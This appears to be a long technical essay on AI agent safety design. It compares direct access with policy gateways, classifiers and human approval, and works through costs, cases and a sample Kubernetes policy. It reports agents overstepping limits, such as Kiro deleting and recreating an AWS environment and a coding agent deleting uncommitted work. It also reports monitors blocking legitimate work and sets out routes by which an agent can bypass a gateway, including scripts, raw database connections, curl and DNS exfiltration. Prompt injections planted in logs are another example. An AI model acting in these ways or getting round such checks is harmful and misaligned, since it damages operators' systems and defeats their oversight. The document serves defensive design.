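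Some actions, such as sending an email, have no dry run, although the gateway can still show the recipient and the text. A preview can also go out of date. If a dry run at 2 pm shows that a command would delete 12 expired bookings, and someone approves it at 5 pm, the command may delete 40. The gateway should repeat the preview just before the action and require new approval if the result has changed.

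Finally, a gateway can keep its record outside the agent's environment, where the agent can't edit it. Errico asks for tamper-evident records, which reveal any later change. The target system's log might show only that a service account restarted something at 3 am. The gateway's record can also show who asked the agent for help, what the agent requested and who approved it.

### A sample policy for a production cluster

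Podala Narasimha includes a short policy for an agent that manages a Kubernetes cluster, a group of servers that Kubernetes runs together. The gateway sends the agent's identity, the tool's name and the arguments to a separate program that applies the rules. That program denies any request that no rule allows.

The policy relies on namespaces, which are named sections of a cluster. Each agent has a list of its own namespaces, and those for live services have names that start with "prod-".

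| The agent asks to | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read a service's logs in one of its namespaces | Allow | Reading is on the list of safe tools |
| Open a pull request in an approved repository | Allow | A colleague reviews it before merging |
| Restart a live service | Hold for approval | Restarting is on the list of disruptive tools |
| Scale a live service from six copies to three | Hold for approval | Scaling is on the same list |
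| Scale any service to zero | Refuse | A rule forbids it |
| Read logs in another team's namespace | Refuse | A rule forbids it |
| Restart a service in staging | Refuse | No rule allows it |
| Delete a service | Refuse | No rule allows it |

The refusal in staging looks like a mistake. Elsewhere in the paper, Podala Narasimha recommends letting agents make changes freely in development, and in staging as long as someone gets a notification. The policy's only rule on disruptive tools applies to namespaces starting with "prod-", so as printed, an agent can restart a live service with approval but can't restart a test copy at all.

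This error is on the safe side, but the obvious fix might be unsafe. An engineer could allow disruptive changes in any namespace whose name doesn't start with "prod-". If one team has called its live namespace "payments-live", the agent could then restart its services without asking anyone. A safer rule would allow disruptive changes only in test namespaces listed by name.

The ban also covers only cuts to zero copies. Cutting a busy service from 20 copies to one could take it down just as effectively, and the policy leaves that decision to the person who approves the request.

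A second check runs inside Kubernetes and examines changes whether or not they come through the gateway. It prevents agents' accounts from deleting a service or scaling one to zero, even if an agent steals its own cluster token and bypasses the gateway. The sample covers only accounts in the "agents" namespace, but in the full design, tool servers in another namespace make the changes. An operator who copies the sample therefore has to add the tool servers' accounts too.

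Podala Narasimha gives the example of an attacker who plants an instruction in a service's logs to free up capacity by scaling the checkout service to zero. If an agent reads the instruction and obeys it, the gateway would reject the request, or Kubernetes would if someone had misconfigured the gateway. Podala Narasimha supports this with reasoning, not tests, and reports no measurements of attacks, delays or costs.

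### How an agent can get around a gateway

All of this depends on complete mediation, and three kinds of access commonly break it.

The first is the command line, because an agent that has one and a working login can run Kubernetes' own command, `kubectl`, and ignore the gateway's tools. Sending commands through a gateway only partly solves this, because a command can run a whole program. If the agent writes a script and then runs `python fix.py`, the gateway has to examine the script to determine what the command will do.

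Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a version of this problem. Many users had allowed Claude Code to run shell commands or Python scripts without asking. Auto mode suspends these permissions because they would let the commands most capable of doing damage bypass its automatic check. Anthropic concedes that its list of permissions to suspend will inevitably be incomplete.

Similarly, a gateway that only relays a raw database connection may check who opens it but not the statements that follow. Checking each statement is better, but databases offer many ways to do the same thing. Even if a rule blocks the command that copies a table to an outside program, the agent could still read the table one page at a time. It is safer to offer the agent a few specific operations, such as "look up a booking" and "cancel a booking", and keep the database's address and password out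 of the agent's environment.

An agent can also make direct web calls, as the PocketOS agent did with `curl`. The remedy is to limit its outbound connections. In Podala Narasimha's design, the agent can connect only to the gateway, the model provider and the service that looks up domain names, so it can't contact the cluster's control system. But the sample network rule lets it look up any domain name, and attackers can smuggle out small amounts of data in those names.

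A gateway can also miss side effects of the tools on a tool server. It may approve a request to "create a report" without any sign that the tool also emails the report to a mailing list. To find these side effects, someone has to read the tool's code or watch what it does in a test.

An operator can test for these gaps from inside the agent's environment by trying to use each protected system without the gateway. Every attempt should fail. Podala Narasimha also suggests switching off one layer of protection at a time and checking that the next one stops the action. This is best done on a test system.

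### The AWS Cost Explorer outage

Around 15 December 2025 (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1442*, 2026), AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending, stopped working in one region of mainland China. Two months later, the Financial Times reported that an AI agent was involved, citing four people familiar with the matter.

According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarises that report, engineers had allowed Amazon's coding agent Kiro to make changes. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated the agent as an extension of the engineer using it and gave it the same permissions. Such changes would normally have needed a second person's approval, but these engineers could make them without it.

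Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It called the event extremely limited and said no customers had contacted it about the interruption. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". It also said it was a coincidence that AI tools were involved, because the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand.

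The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Both describe an engineer whose permissions were too broad, and Amazon doesn't deny in its rebuttal that Kiro deleted the environment. Amazon is right that a person with those permissions could have done the same, but a person might not have chosen to.

It also isn't clear whether anyone approved the deletion. CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* quotes AWS as saying that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action. Either the engineer approved the deletion, and one person's approval wasn't a sufficient check, or the engineer had set Kiro not to ask.

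A gateway that held the deletion until a second person approved it might have prevented the outage. A role with narrower permissions might also have prevented it, without a gateway. Afterwards, AWS made peer review mandatory for production access and trained its staff. The case is therefore better evidence for a second reviewer than for a gateway in particular.

The Financial Times reported a second incident, involving another Amazon coding tool. Amazon had told the newspaper that this incident didn't affect a customer-facing AWS service, but it then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the incident happened in an internal system.

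A similar dispute followed in March 2026 over outages on Amazon's shopping site. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone removed the reference before staff were to discuss it. Amazon said only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that its systems had let a user's error have a "broader impact than it should have". In both disputes, Amazon's explanation is that one mistake could do too much damage.

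### Fixed rules and model-based checks

A gateway's value depends on how well it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Fixed rules are fast and give the same answer every time, so an engineer can predict what they will do. In *AgentTrust*, Yang (2026) tested how these rules compare with language models used as judges.

AgentTrust checks each action before it runs and returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, hold for review or block. It first applies 170 fixed rules that match dangerous patterns in a command's text. A language model can then judge the actions that the rules don't settle.

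The rules alone gave exactly the right verdict on 95.4% of 630 actions of familiar types, but on only 48.1% of 189 realistic actions from a separate collection. In that collection, they let through 52.9% of the dangerous actions and flagged 22.4% of the harmless ones. Three strong models from Anthropic and OpenAI, working without the rules, scored 83.6% to 85.2% on the same 189 actions and let through 1.1% to 4.6% of the dangerous ones.

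Yang then wrote more rules for cloud services and similar systems, using other examples of the same kinds of threat. Accuracy on the 189 actions rose to only 56%, and in three of the eight categories, including databases, it didn't change. Yang says this is because harmful and harmless actions can look the same. A command that uploads a file to the company's approved storage could be sending a finished program or a list of stolen passwords.

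This shows a weakness in rules that check only the text of a command, but Yang overstates it by saying that rules in general can't catch such threats. In one of Yang's examples, an engineer reading a password to fix a service and a thief stealing it use identical commands. A model that receives only the command can't tell them apart either. It needs the user's request or the session history, and fixed rules can use some of that too. The collection is also small, and attacks make up a far larger share of it than they would of ordinary work.

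Alone, the strong models did worse than the rules on the familiar actions, scoring 76.2% to 91.0%. Combining the two worked best. The rules gave the first verdict, and a model could only make it stricter, and only when the model was confident. This raised accuracy to 98.3% and cut missed dangers from 6.1% to 0.9% without adding false alarms.

*AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) lets the material an agent reads inform its decisions but not authorise its actions. A web page may suggest an email address, for example, but only the user or the company's policy can authorise sending anything to it. For each request, AIRGuard identifies the type of operation, the target, the likely effect and the material that prompted it, then checks whether the task covers the action. If it doesn't, AIRGuard can block the action, ask the user, inspect a script or run the script in a sandbox. It also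 keeps a history of the agent's actions, so it can stop an agent that reads a password and then contacts an outside server.

The researchers tested this on two benchmarks. AgentTrap hides attacks in add-on skills and helper files, and DTAP-150 uses tasks from fields such as finance, law and coding. The results below are for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Benchmark | Guard | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
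|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTrap | None | 36.3% | 88% |
| AgentTrap | AIRGuard | 5.5% | 84% |
| DTAP-150 | None | 7% | 90% |
| DTAP-150 | AIRGuard | 1% | 72% |

On DTAP-150, AIRGuard stopped 6 more attacks out of 100, but the agent completed 9 fewer legitimate tasks out of 50. Attacks are much rarer in ordinary work than in a benchmark. If one task in 1,000 contained an attack, then at the same rates the agent would complete about 3,000 fewer legitimate tasks for each attack prevented. That might be acceptable for an agent that makes large bank transfers, where a person can take over the refused tasks, but it would make no sense for one that formats reports.

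Some of the successes also came from blocking ordinary work. In one AgentTrap case, the attack was meant to produce a misleading ranking of suppliers. AIRGuard blocked the agent from opening the supplier list, and the agent never produced a ranking. This counts as a prevented attack, but the same block would also have stopped a user from getting an honest ranking.

The researchers also tested whether instructions alone would be enough, using OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini on DTAP-150. Putting AIRGuard's policy in the model's prompt reduced successful attacks only from 22% to 17%. Enforcing it with a separate program reduced them to 4%, although the share of tasks completed fell from 86% to 75%. This is good evidence for putting the check outside the model. An outside check doesn't help if the agent's code runs somewhere that AIRGuard can't monitor, a limitation Qin and colleagues acknowledge.

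Vendors are now trying to make fixed rules easier to write. In December 2026 AWS previewed Greenlight, which turns a company's written policies into rules for agents. Millward (2026), in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, reports that Greenlight uses automated reasoning, a form of mathematical proof, to find gaps and conflicts in those rules. It also blocks tool calls that break them, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*.

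*AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) quotes AWS chief executive Matt Garman's argument for the gateway, which is that an error rate of 0.1% per step leaves about a 35% chance of success over 1,000 steps. The arithmetic is roughly right (0.999^1,000 is about 0.37), but it assumes that any single error ruins the job, and agents often notice and correct their mistakes. A proof can also show only that an action complies with the rules, and the rules may allow a mistake.

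### Human approval and Anthropic's classifier

A person can catch mistakes that no rule covers, but only by paying attention. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users accept 93% of its permission requests, so most of the interruptions change nothing. Users may still be reading carefully, since most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would accept them too.

Auto mode replaces most of these requests with a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block an action. Claude Code automatically allows reading files and editing the project, because the user can undo edits with version control. The classifier checks all other actions, including shell commands and web requests.

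The gateway receives the user's messages and the agent's requested actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something harmful, or tool results, where prompt injections usually appear. A quick first pass flags anything suspicious, and a slower second pass rechecks what the first flagged.

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| Actions | Number | Classifier's errors |
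|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work by Anthropic's employees | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones |
| Real cases where the agent did more than the user had authorised | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant to accidents because it comes from real mistakes. It is also the least certain, because it is based on only about nine missed actions. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

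In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), for instance, hasn't clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic considers auto mode a big improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who read every request. It advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes infrastructure.

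False alarms do little harm here because the agent receives the reason for each block and can usually find another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code stops and prompts the user. If no user is present, it ends the session. This limit also helps security, because an agent with unlimited retries might eventually get a harmful request past the classifier.

The refund agent shows how the three kinds of check differ. Suppose a support worker asks for a refund of order 1182, and the agent requests one for order 1128. A fixed limit of $500 allows the request if the amount is within the limit. A model that has the support worker's message can detect that the order numbers don't match. A person can too, but might miss it after reviewing dozens of refunds that afternoon. If the agent instead requests a refund of $50,000, the fixed limit always blocks it, without anyone having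 to judge the request.

Fixed rules suit hard limits, a model suits requests whose meaning depends on context, and human review suits the few actions that are both lasting and unusual. People are more likely to read each request if they review only five a day.

### What a gateway costs

The most visible cost is delay. Yang's simulation had to consult a model for 44% to 50% of actions, while the developers of one AWS agent found that about 3% of its calls did anything other than read. With those shares and some invented waiting times, a run of 300 calls might look like this:

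| Check | Calls it applies to | Time for each | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 300 | 0.05 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Model-based check | 150 | 2 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Human approval | 9 | 10 minutes | 90 minutes |

Nearly all of the delay comes from waiting for people to approve actions, and at night a ten-minute wait can become eight hours. An operator who wants a faster gateway should therefore require fewer approvals, or make sure someone is available to give them, before trying to speed up the software.

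Rules also need upkeep. When the ticket company adds a tool or changes its billing service, someone has to update and retest the rules. Podala Narasimha's gateway suspends any tool server whose tool descriptions change, in case an attacker has added hidden instructions, so even a routine update needs a review. If there are several layers of rules, someone also has to check that they still agree. Model-based checks need maintenance too. Yang had to set the confidence threshold by hand for each provider's models, and a company that switches models would have to set it again.

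A rule that nobody maintains may become too strict or too loose. People notice when a rule is too strict because it stops their work, and they may give the agent a direct token that is meant to be temporary. A rule that is too loose may go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

When the gateway is down, agents can't use the systems behind it. A gateway with 99.9% uptime is down for about 43 minutes a month. The operator could let requests through unchecked during an outage, but then an attacker could remove the protection by crashing the gateway. It is safer to block actions that could do lasting harm until the gateway is back. Agents can keep reading data through a separate read-only account if a leak wouldn't be serious.

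When an agent helps to repair outages, the same failure could take down both the gateway and the service the agent is meant to fix. Engineers should have separate emergency access, with credentials the agent can't obtain.

A gateway also puts credentials in one place. An attacker who takes it over might get credentials for billing, email and the production database at once, whereas one who breaks into the refund agent's sandbox under direct access gets a single token. Podala Narasimha's design reduces this risk by keeping credentials in separate tool servers, each with as few permissions as possible. But an attacker who controls the gateway could still send requests to all of those servers, so each server should enforce its own limits.

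The gateway's logs also need protection. Qin and colleagues warn that such logs can contain file paths, tool arguments and details of users' tasks. Leaking a log of every refund and customer email could do as much damage as leaking the customer database.

### Cheaper measures that may be enough

Other measures can often provide the protection an agent needs at a lower cost, especially if the company already has them.

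| Measure | What it can replace | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Soft delete | Approval before deletions | Overwriting, leaks, payments, and deletions that nobody notices in time |
| Read-only accounts or copies | Checks on changes | Leaks |
| Spending caps | Budgets in a gateway | Cheap actions that do serious harm |
| Existing deployment review | Approval of changes to code and configuration | Commands that go straight to a live system |
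| Rules in the target system | Checks on arguments | Combinations of actions across several systems |

Railway's 48-hour undo is an example of soft delete. As with backups, the operator should check that the agent's credential can't permanently erase the deleted items. Some services keep deleted items for a month but let any administrator permanently remove them immediately.

Read-only access can cover a surprising amount of work. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms for AWS's Kiro team using read-only access to the team's AWS accounts. In one case, it diagnosed a fault in under 14 minutes and left an engineer to decide what to do. Of its tool calls, 96.9% only read information, so the team needs extra checks for just the remaining 3.1%. The team uses the write-up to promote Kiro, so its praise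 for the agent should be treated with some caution, but the arrangement is easy to copy.

Spending caps are even simpler. *Amazon's $1.8m Claude blunder shows AI's runaway costs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon spent $1.8 million on an AI job that ran 860% over budget and then failed. If the final cost was 9.6 times the budget, the budget was about $190,000, and a cap at that amount would have saved about $1.6 million. *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that nobody noticed the overspending for nearly five months. The cap has to stop the work, because an email alert might go unread for just as long. AWS has since previewed dollar limits on what customers' agents can spend on models (KBY Technologies, *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight*, 2026).

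Many companies already require a colleague to review code before it goes live, and an agent can use the same process for much of its work. Podala Narasimha suggests giving agents a way to propose every change they might otherwise make directly. To give a service more memory, for example, an agent opens a pull request that changes the service's configuration file. A colleague reviews and merges it, and a separate program applies the change. The company gets approval, a preview, a history of the change and a way to undo it, without an action gateway. However, this process is too slow for an urgent repair, and a reviewer can still miss a subtle error.

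The target system may also be able to check arguments. Kubernetes can block a request to scale a service to zero, as the second check in Podala Narasimha's design does. A database can reject a booking with a negative price, and some payment services can limit the size of a refund. These rules apply whichever route the agent takes, so they can be harder to bypass than a gateway. But a payment service has no record of the suspicious email the agent has just read, and a database can't get confirmation from the sales manager that 5,000 customers wanted to cancel.

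## Making the decision, with worked cases

Once an operator has listed what an agent can reach, graded the possible damage and tested the limits, they can decide how the agent should get its access. It is best to decide separately for each action, because one agent may both run tests and issue refunds, and these carry very different risks.

### The procedure

1. Find the worst outcome the agent can reach. If the organisation couldn't tolerate it, remove the access or put it behind a gateway, however unlikely the outcome seems.
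2. Check whether everything else the agent can reach is disposable, meaning that rebuilding its environment would remove every effect. If so, allow direct access.
3. For whatever remains, add any cheap limits that are available, such as a spending cap or soft delete. Then compare the cost of a gateway with the losses it would still prevent.

The first step ignores probability because the expected loss is misleading when a single loss could ruin the organisation. Suppose the ticket company has $2 million in the bank, and an agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a $20 million loss. The expected loss is only $200 a year, which seems too little to justify buying a gateway, but the company wouldn't survive a $20 million loss. Any estimate of such a small probability is also little more than a guess, so the decision shouldn't depend on it.

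Managers have to judge which outcomes are intolerable. They can ask whether the organisation would survive, whether it could compensate the people harmed, and whether it would break the law. They should consider only outcomes that the inventory shows the agent could cause, because people can imagine a disaster for any agent. For example, they can rule out an agent emptying the company's account if it has no route to the payment system.

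If the task doesn't require the dangerous access, removing it takes less work and is more reliable than adding a gateway. A gateway that stops 83% of harmful requests still allows about one in six. If an action could have an intolerable outcome, the gateway therefore needs a fixed rule that always blocks that action, or at least holds every request for a person to review.

Approval makes a mistake less likely but no easier to reverse. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action, whoever authorises it. If a manager approves a payout to the wrong account, the money is as hard to recover as it would be without the approval.

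### Comparing the costs

In the third step, a gateway pays for itself when

N · p · m · L > C + N · f · h

The left side is the loss the gateway prevents in a year, and the right side is what the gateway costs. The figures below describe an agent that manages the ticket company's live services. They are illustrative except for m and f, which come from Anthropic's tests of Claude Code's automatic check.

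| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative figure |
|---|---|---|
| N | Actions a year | 20,000 |
| p | Share of actions that are harmful | 1 in 10,000 |
| m | Share of harmful actions the gateway stops | 0.83 |
| L | Average loss from a harmful action | $40,000 |
| C | Yearly cost of running the gateway | $30,000 |
| f | Share of harmless actions the gateway blocks | 0.004 |
| h | Cost of each false block | $5 |

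The agent takes two harmful actions a year (20,000 ÷ 10,000). The gateway stops 1.66 of them on average, which avoids $66,400 in losses. It also blocks about 80 harmless actions at $5 each, which adds $400 and brings its total cost to $30,400. The company saves a net $36,000 a year.

If the same agent works in a sandbox where a harmful action wastes only $50 of someone's time, the gateway prevents $83 in losses a year but still costs $30,400. It would break even only if about one action in 27 were harmful, and nobody would keep using an agent that caused harm that often.

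Cheap limits should be in place before the calculation because they reduce L. If the company can already restore any service within minutes, a harmful action might cost $2,000 instead of $40,000. The gateway would then prevent only $3,320 in losses a year.

False blocks can matter more than the example suggests. Yang's original rules had a false-block rate of 22.4% on realistic actions. At that rate, the company would face about 4,480 false blocks a year. If each cost $5, the total would be $22,400, and the gateway would still pay for itself. If each took $20 of an engineer's time, the total would be almost $90,000, and the gateway would cost more than it saved.

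The average loss can also hide a disaster. If 99 harmful actions cost $1,000 each and one costs $3.9 million, the average is about $40,000. A company that couldn't survive the $3.9 million loss should have dealt with it in the first step.

### Why the rate of harmful actions is so uncertain

The least certain figure is p, and a tenfold error in either direction is quite possible. The table varies only p and keeps the example's other figures the same.

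| Share of harmful actions | Harmful actions | Loss avoided each year | Result after paying $30,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 a year | $664,000 | $633,600 ahead |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 a year | $66,400 | $36,000 ahead |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 every 5 years | $6,640 | $23,760 behind |

The break-even point is about one harmful action every 13 months. An engineer may find it harder to estimate a rate per action than to judge whether the agent will do serious damage more often than that. For the sandbox, p hardly matters, because even a tenfold increase in p would raise the avoided loss to only $830.

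Benchmarks can't supply p. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark in which agents completed the task but also did something unsafe in 66% of 6,560 runs, and warns that this is not a production incident rate. Using 66% as p would imply that the ticket company's gateway prevents about $440 million of losses a year.

Records of ordinary work are more useful. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real coding sessions and found 11 cases of damage that was hard to reverse, or about one in 1,900 sessions. The paper also cites a study of 6,000 sessions with more than 355,000 tool calls, or about 59 per session. If the 20,574 sessions had the same average, the rate would be roughly 1 in 110,000 actions, close to the bottom row of the table.

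The true rate could be much higher. Tang and colleagues counted a problem only if the developer objected to it in the conversation, so they missed damage that nobody noticed or that developers fixed without comment. They used a language model to judge severity, and its ratings matched those of human experts only 64% of the time. The developers had also chosen to make their sessions public, so they may not be typical.

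These developers were also catching mistakes as they happened. Of the problems that were visibly resolved, 91% took an explicit correction from the developer, which an unattended agent would not get. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so many of them are still watching.

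Even an accurate average might not apply to a particular agent. When Wang and colleagues replicated incidents, differences between the replications explained 75% of the variation in how often harm occurred, while differences between models explained 2%. This suggests that removing a hazard, such as a test suite that uses the live database, will usually lower p more than switching models. The choice of model may still matter in some cases, since all five models tested were fairly recent.

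N and p also need to count the same actions. If only 3% of an agent's calls change anything, an operator can count all calls and use a low rate of harm, or count only the calls that make changes and use a rate about 33 times as high. Combining the count from one method with the rate from the other would make the gateway look far more or less valuable than it is.

The share of actions that are irreversible is useful for planning approvals, but it is not the same as p. Anthropic sampled nearly one million tool calls by its customers' agents and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Most of those emails were presumably correct. At the same rate, an agent that takes 20,000 actions a year would take 160 irreversible ones, and a person could review them all in about 13 hours at five minutes each. A Claude model classified the calls, and nearly half were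 for software engineering, so other agents may have a very different share.

A three-month trial without a harmful action would also be only weak evidence that the rate is 1 in 100,000 rather than 1 in 10,000. The ticket company's agent would have a 95% chance of getting through the trial at the lower rate, and about a 61% chance at the higher one.

### A coding agent with a throwaway test database

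This agent can have direct access. It edits a copy of the code and tests it on a database of invented bookings, and it passes the sandbox checklist, so the procedure ends at the second step.

Stripe's *Minions* describes this arrangement on a large scale. The payments company runs unattended coding agents on standard, easily replaced cloud machines that are ready within ten seconds. The machines can't reach real user data, production services, or arbitrary internet addresses, so Stripe gives the agents full permissions there and never asks anyone to confirm a command. Each week it merges over 1,300 of their pull requests, all reviewed by people.

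Stripe had built these machines for its human engineers before coding agents existed, so it already had most of what it needed. A smaller company might have to spend weeks creating fake data and setting up a separate network. That could cost more than a simple gateway, although human developers would benefit from the safer environment too.

The agent could still lose some of its own work. Tang and colleagues found hard-to-reverse cases, including one in which an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted uncommitted work. The program that runs the sandbox should therefore copy finished work out at regular intervals.

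### A support agent that issues refunds

The ticket company should put refunds behind a gateway, but not because of ordinary mistakes. Suppose the agent issues 12,000 refunds a year, each for $80, and sends one in 1,000 to the wrong order. The company loses $960 a year, and a gateway might prevent about $800 of that.

The bigger danger is one very bad run, perhaps set off by a prompt injection in a customer's email. A general refund token with no quota would let the agent issue $720,000 of refunds in 15 minutes, which could be intolerable for a small company.

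If the billing service can issue a token that covers only refunds, and can enforce a limit for each order and a low daily total, direct access may be enough, because the worst run might then cost a few hundred dollars. Otherwise, a small gateway that handles only refunds can supply the missing limits.

Agent software may not check refunds by default. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) examined the default settings of popular toolkits, including LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's own toolkit for agents. All of them left it to the developer to decide whether a particular call was allowed. In the paper's demonstration, an unauthorised payout reached a simulated payment system when nothing checked the call, but a check on the call's arguments blocked the same request.

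The same check also rejects an amount of "NaN", a special value meaning "not a number". A rule that rejects anything over $500 could let NaN through, because any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false. Allowing only amounts between zero and the limit is safer.

The gateway should check permissions again for every request. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a support agent keeps using permission decisions it saved at start-up. An attacker who has taken over the agent's scheduling tool uses those saved decisions to reach account functions, then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

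The ticket company should reserve human approval for unusual refunds. When Wang and colleagues had a simulated user confirm actions, none of the five models caused harm across 135 sessions in total. But one model completed only 7 of 27 tasks with confirmation, compared with 94 of 234 without a defence. The comparison is rough because the tasks weren't all the same. The simulated user also never got tired or careless, as a real person might. The company could sensibly start by automatically approving refunds up to the price of the order, with a daily limit, and sending the rest to a person.

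### An agent that deploys services

People often give deployment agents vague instructions. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) calls an instruction underspecified if it leaves the correct operation, object or scope unstated. Suppose an engineer at the ticket company writes "remove the old booking service", but there are two older versions and a few concert venues still use one of them. The agent may remove the wrong one, or it may remove the right one but also delete the database behind it.

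Podala Narasimha sorts an agent's tools into three groups. "Observe" tools only read, and "propose" tools prepare a change for someone to review, so the agent can use both freely. "Act" tools change a system directly and need approval in production.

The ticket company's first decision is to remove the agent's permission to delete production databases and their backups. Few tasks require that permission, and the company might not survive a mistaken deletion. The agent can have direct read-only access to logs that contain no passwords or customer data. It can propose most other changes as pull requests, which go through the company's existing review with little extra work.

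That leaves urgent changes, such as restarting a failed service at 3 am. If these happen twice a month, an engineer can make them, and the company doesn't need a gateway. If the agent is supposed to handle them every night, it needs a gateway that limits which services it can restart and how often. The company should then redo the cost comparison with only these actions, because the others no longer go through the gateway.

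The gateway can't clarify a vague request, but it can hold the removal of the booking service and show a colleague which version the agent has chosen and who still uses it. The colleague might notice that the agent chose the wrong version, whereas a rule that allows removals would let the mistake through.

### An analyst agent that reads customer records

Direct access may be unsafe even for an agent that only reads, because a leak of customer records does lasting damage. Anthropic argues that a company can use an agent with read-only database access far more broadly than one that writes to production, which is reasonable if the concern is accidental deletion. In Anthropic's study, Claude rated the risk of groups of tool calls from 1 to 10. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4, and deploying fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6. These ratings are a model's estimates, not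 measured harm.

The ticket company's analyst agent mostly answers questions such as which concerts sell out fastest. It can do this with direct access to a nightly copy of the data that leaves out names, contact details and payment information. Its sandbox should have no open internet connection, and its reports should go only to staff who are already allowed to see the data. A rare combination of postcode, age and concert could still identify someone, but the company can make that harder by grouping ages and shortening postcodes.

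Some questions, such as which customers to contact about a cancelled concert, require the full records. The agent should get those records through a gateway that offers a few fixed queries and limits how many records it returns. If the company has 400,000 customers and the gateway returns at most 200 records a day, copying the whole list would take almost five and a half years. A leak of 200 records would still be serious, so the agent also needs restricted outlets.

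A gateway alone would be weak protection, because it might let the agent read a record and then email it in a report. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which proposes a gateway, acknowledges that checking each call's arguments reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

### One agent with both arrangements

Stripe's coding agents combine direct and mediated access, as the deployment and analyst agents do. They can run any command on their own machines, but they look up tickets and internal documents through a central server with nearly 500 tools. Each agent gets a small selection of these tools by default, and separate security controls prevent it from using them destructively.

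The ticket company could do something similar for an agent that investigates and fixes faults in the booking page.

| Action | Arrangement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Run tests on invented bookings | Direct access in the sandbox | A rebuild removes every effect |
| Push a fix to its own branch | Direct access with a one-hour token | A colleague reviews the code before it goes live |
| Look up the live booking that triggered a fault | Gateway | It can return one booking and leave out contact details |
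| Resend a lost ticket | Gateway | It can send only to the address on the booking |
| Cancel a booking | No access | Fixing the page never requires it |

With this combination, the agent might read a malicious instruction in the notes of a live booking and then act on it in the sandbox, where nothing checks its commands. The sandbox also has to contain a token for the gateway, and rebuilding the sandbox won't recall a ticket the agent has resent. The company should therefore add the gateway to the list of permitted destinations and repeat the sandbox test.

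Yirifi's *The AI Tool Gateway Pattern* describes a small company that sorts operations by how easily it can reverse them. Its agents call safe operations as ordinary tools. To run a dangerous one, they have to call a special tool and name both the service and the operation. Both kinds go through Yirifi's own server, so even the operations in its "DIRECT" group don't use direct access in the sense used here.

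Sorting the operations can be difficult. Yirifi lists deleting user data among the operations an AI should never carry out, but also gives `delete_user` as an example of an operation available through the special tool. To avoid this kind of confusion, an operator can list each operation by its exact name and have a second person check the list.

### The disagreement over how much access to allow

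The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies would limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Until security practices and standards mature, they want organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. They also suggest considering alternatives, such as dropping a low-value process instead of automating it. Read strictly, their advice would allow the coding agent above but probably not the other three.

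This view assumes that nobody can yet predict agents' behaviour well enough to rely on it, and that waiting does less harm than a serious incident would. Both assumptions are plausible for the agencies' readers, who include governments and operators of critical infrastructure. They are less convincing for a small shop whose refund agent has a $500 daily limit, and the agencies don't estimate the benefits organisations would lose by waiting. The agencies also tell organisations to require human approval for high-impact actions, which would hardly be necessary if agents did only low-risk work. The guidance makes more sense as a cautious starting point than as a complete ban.

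Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and says its developers are more productive as a result. Its argument that not using agents means giving up too much assumes that engineers can cap the damage an agent does and that the gains are large. Anthropic, which sells the agents, doesn't quantify those gains.

Anthropic's experience may not transfer to other companies. If Claude takes down an internal service, most of the harm falls on Anthropic, which chose to take the risk and has engineers who can restore the service. If a clinic's agent leaks medical records, the harm falls on the patients, and nobody can reverse it. Anthropic also limits the risks it takes, and in April 2026 it decided not to release a model called Claude Mythos Preview because the model could do too much damage.

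Others want checks on every agent. *The policy gate every agent needs before you go to production* (2026), a developer's blog post, argues that every tool call should pass a policy check, even for trusted tools. During a test, the developer's support agent had sent a refund email to the wrong person. *Agent gateway* (Hayes and Downie, 2026), written for IBM, describes a gateway as a single control point for effectively all communication between agents and tools. IBM sells software for managing agents, so it benefits if companies accept this model.

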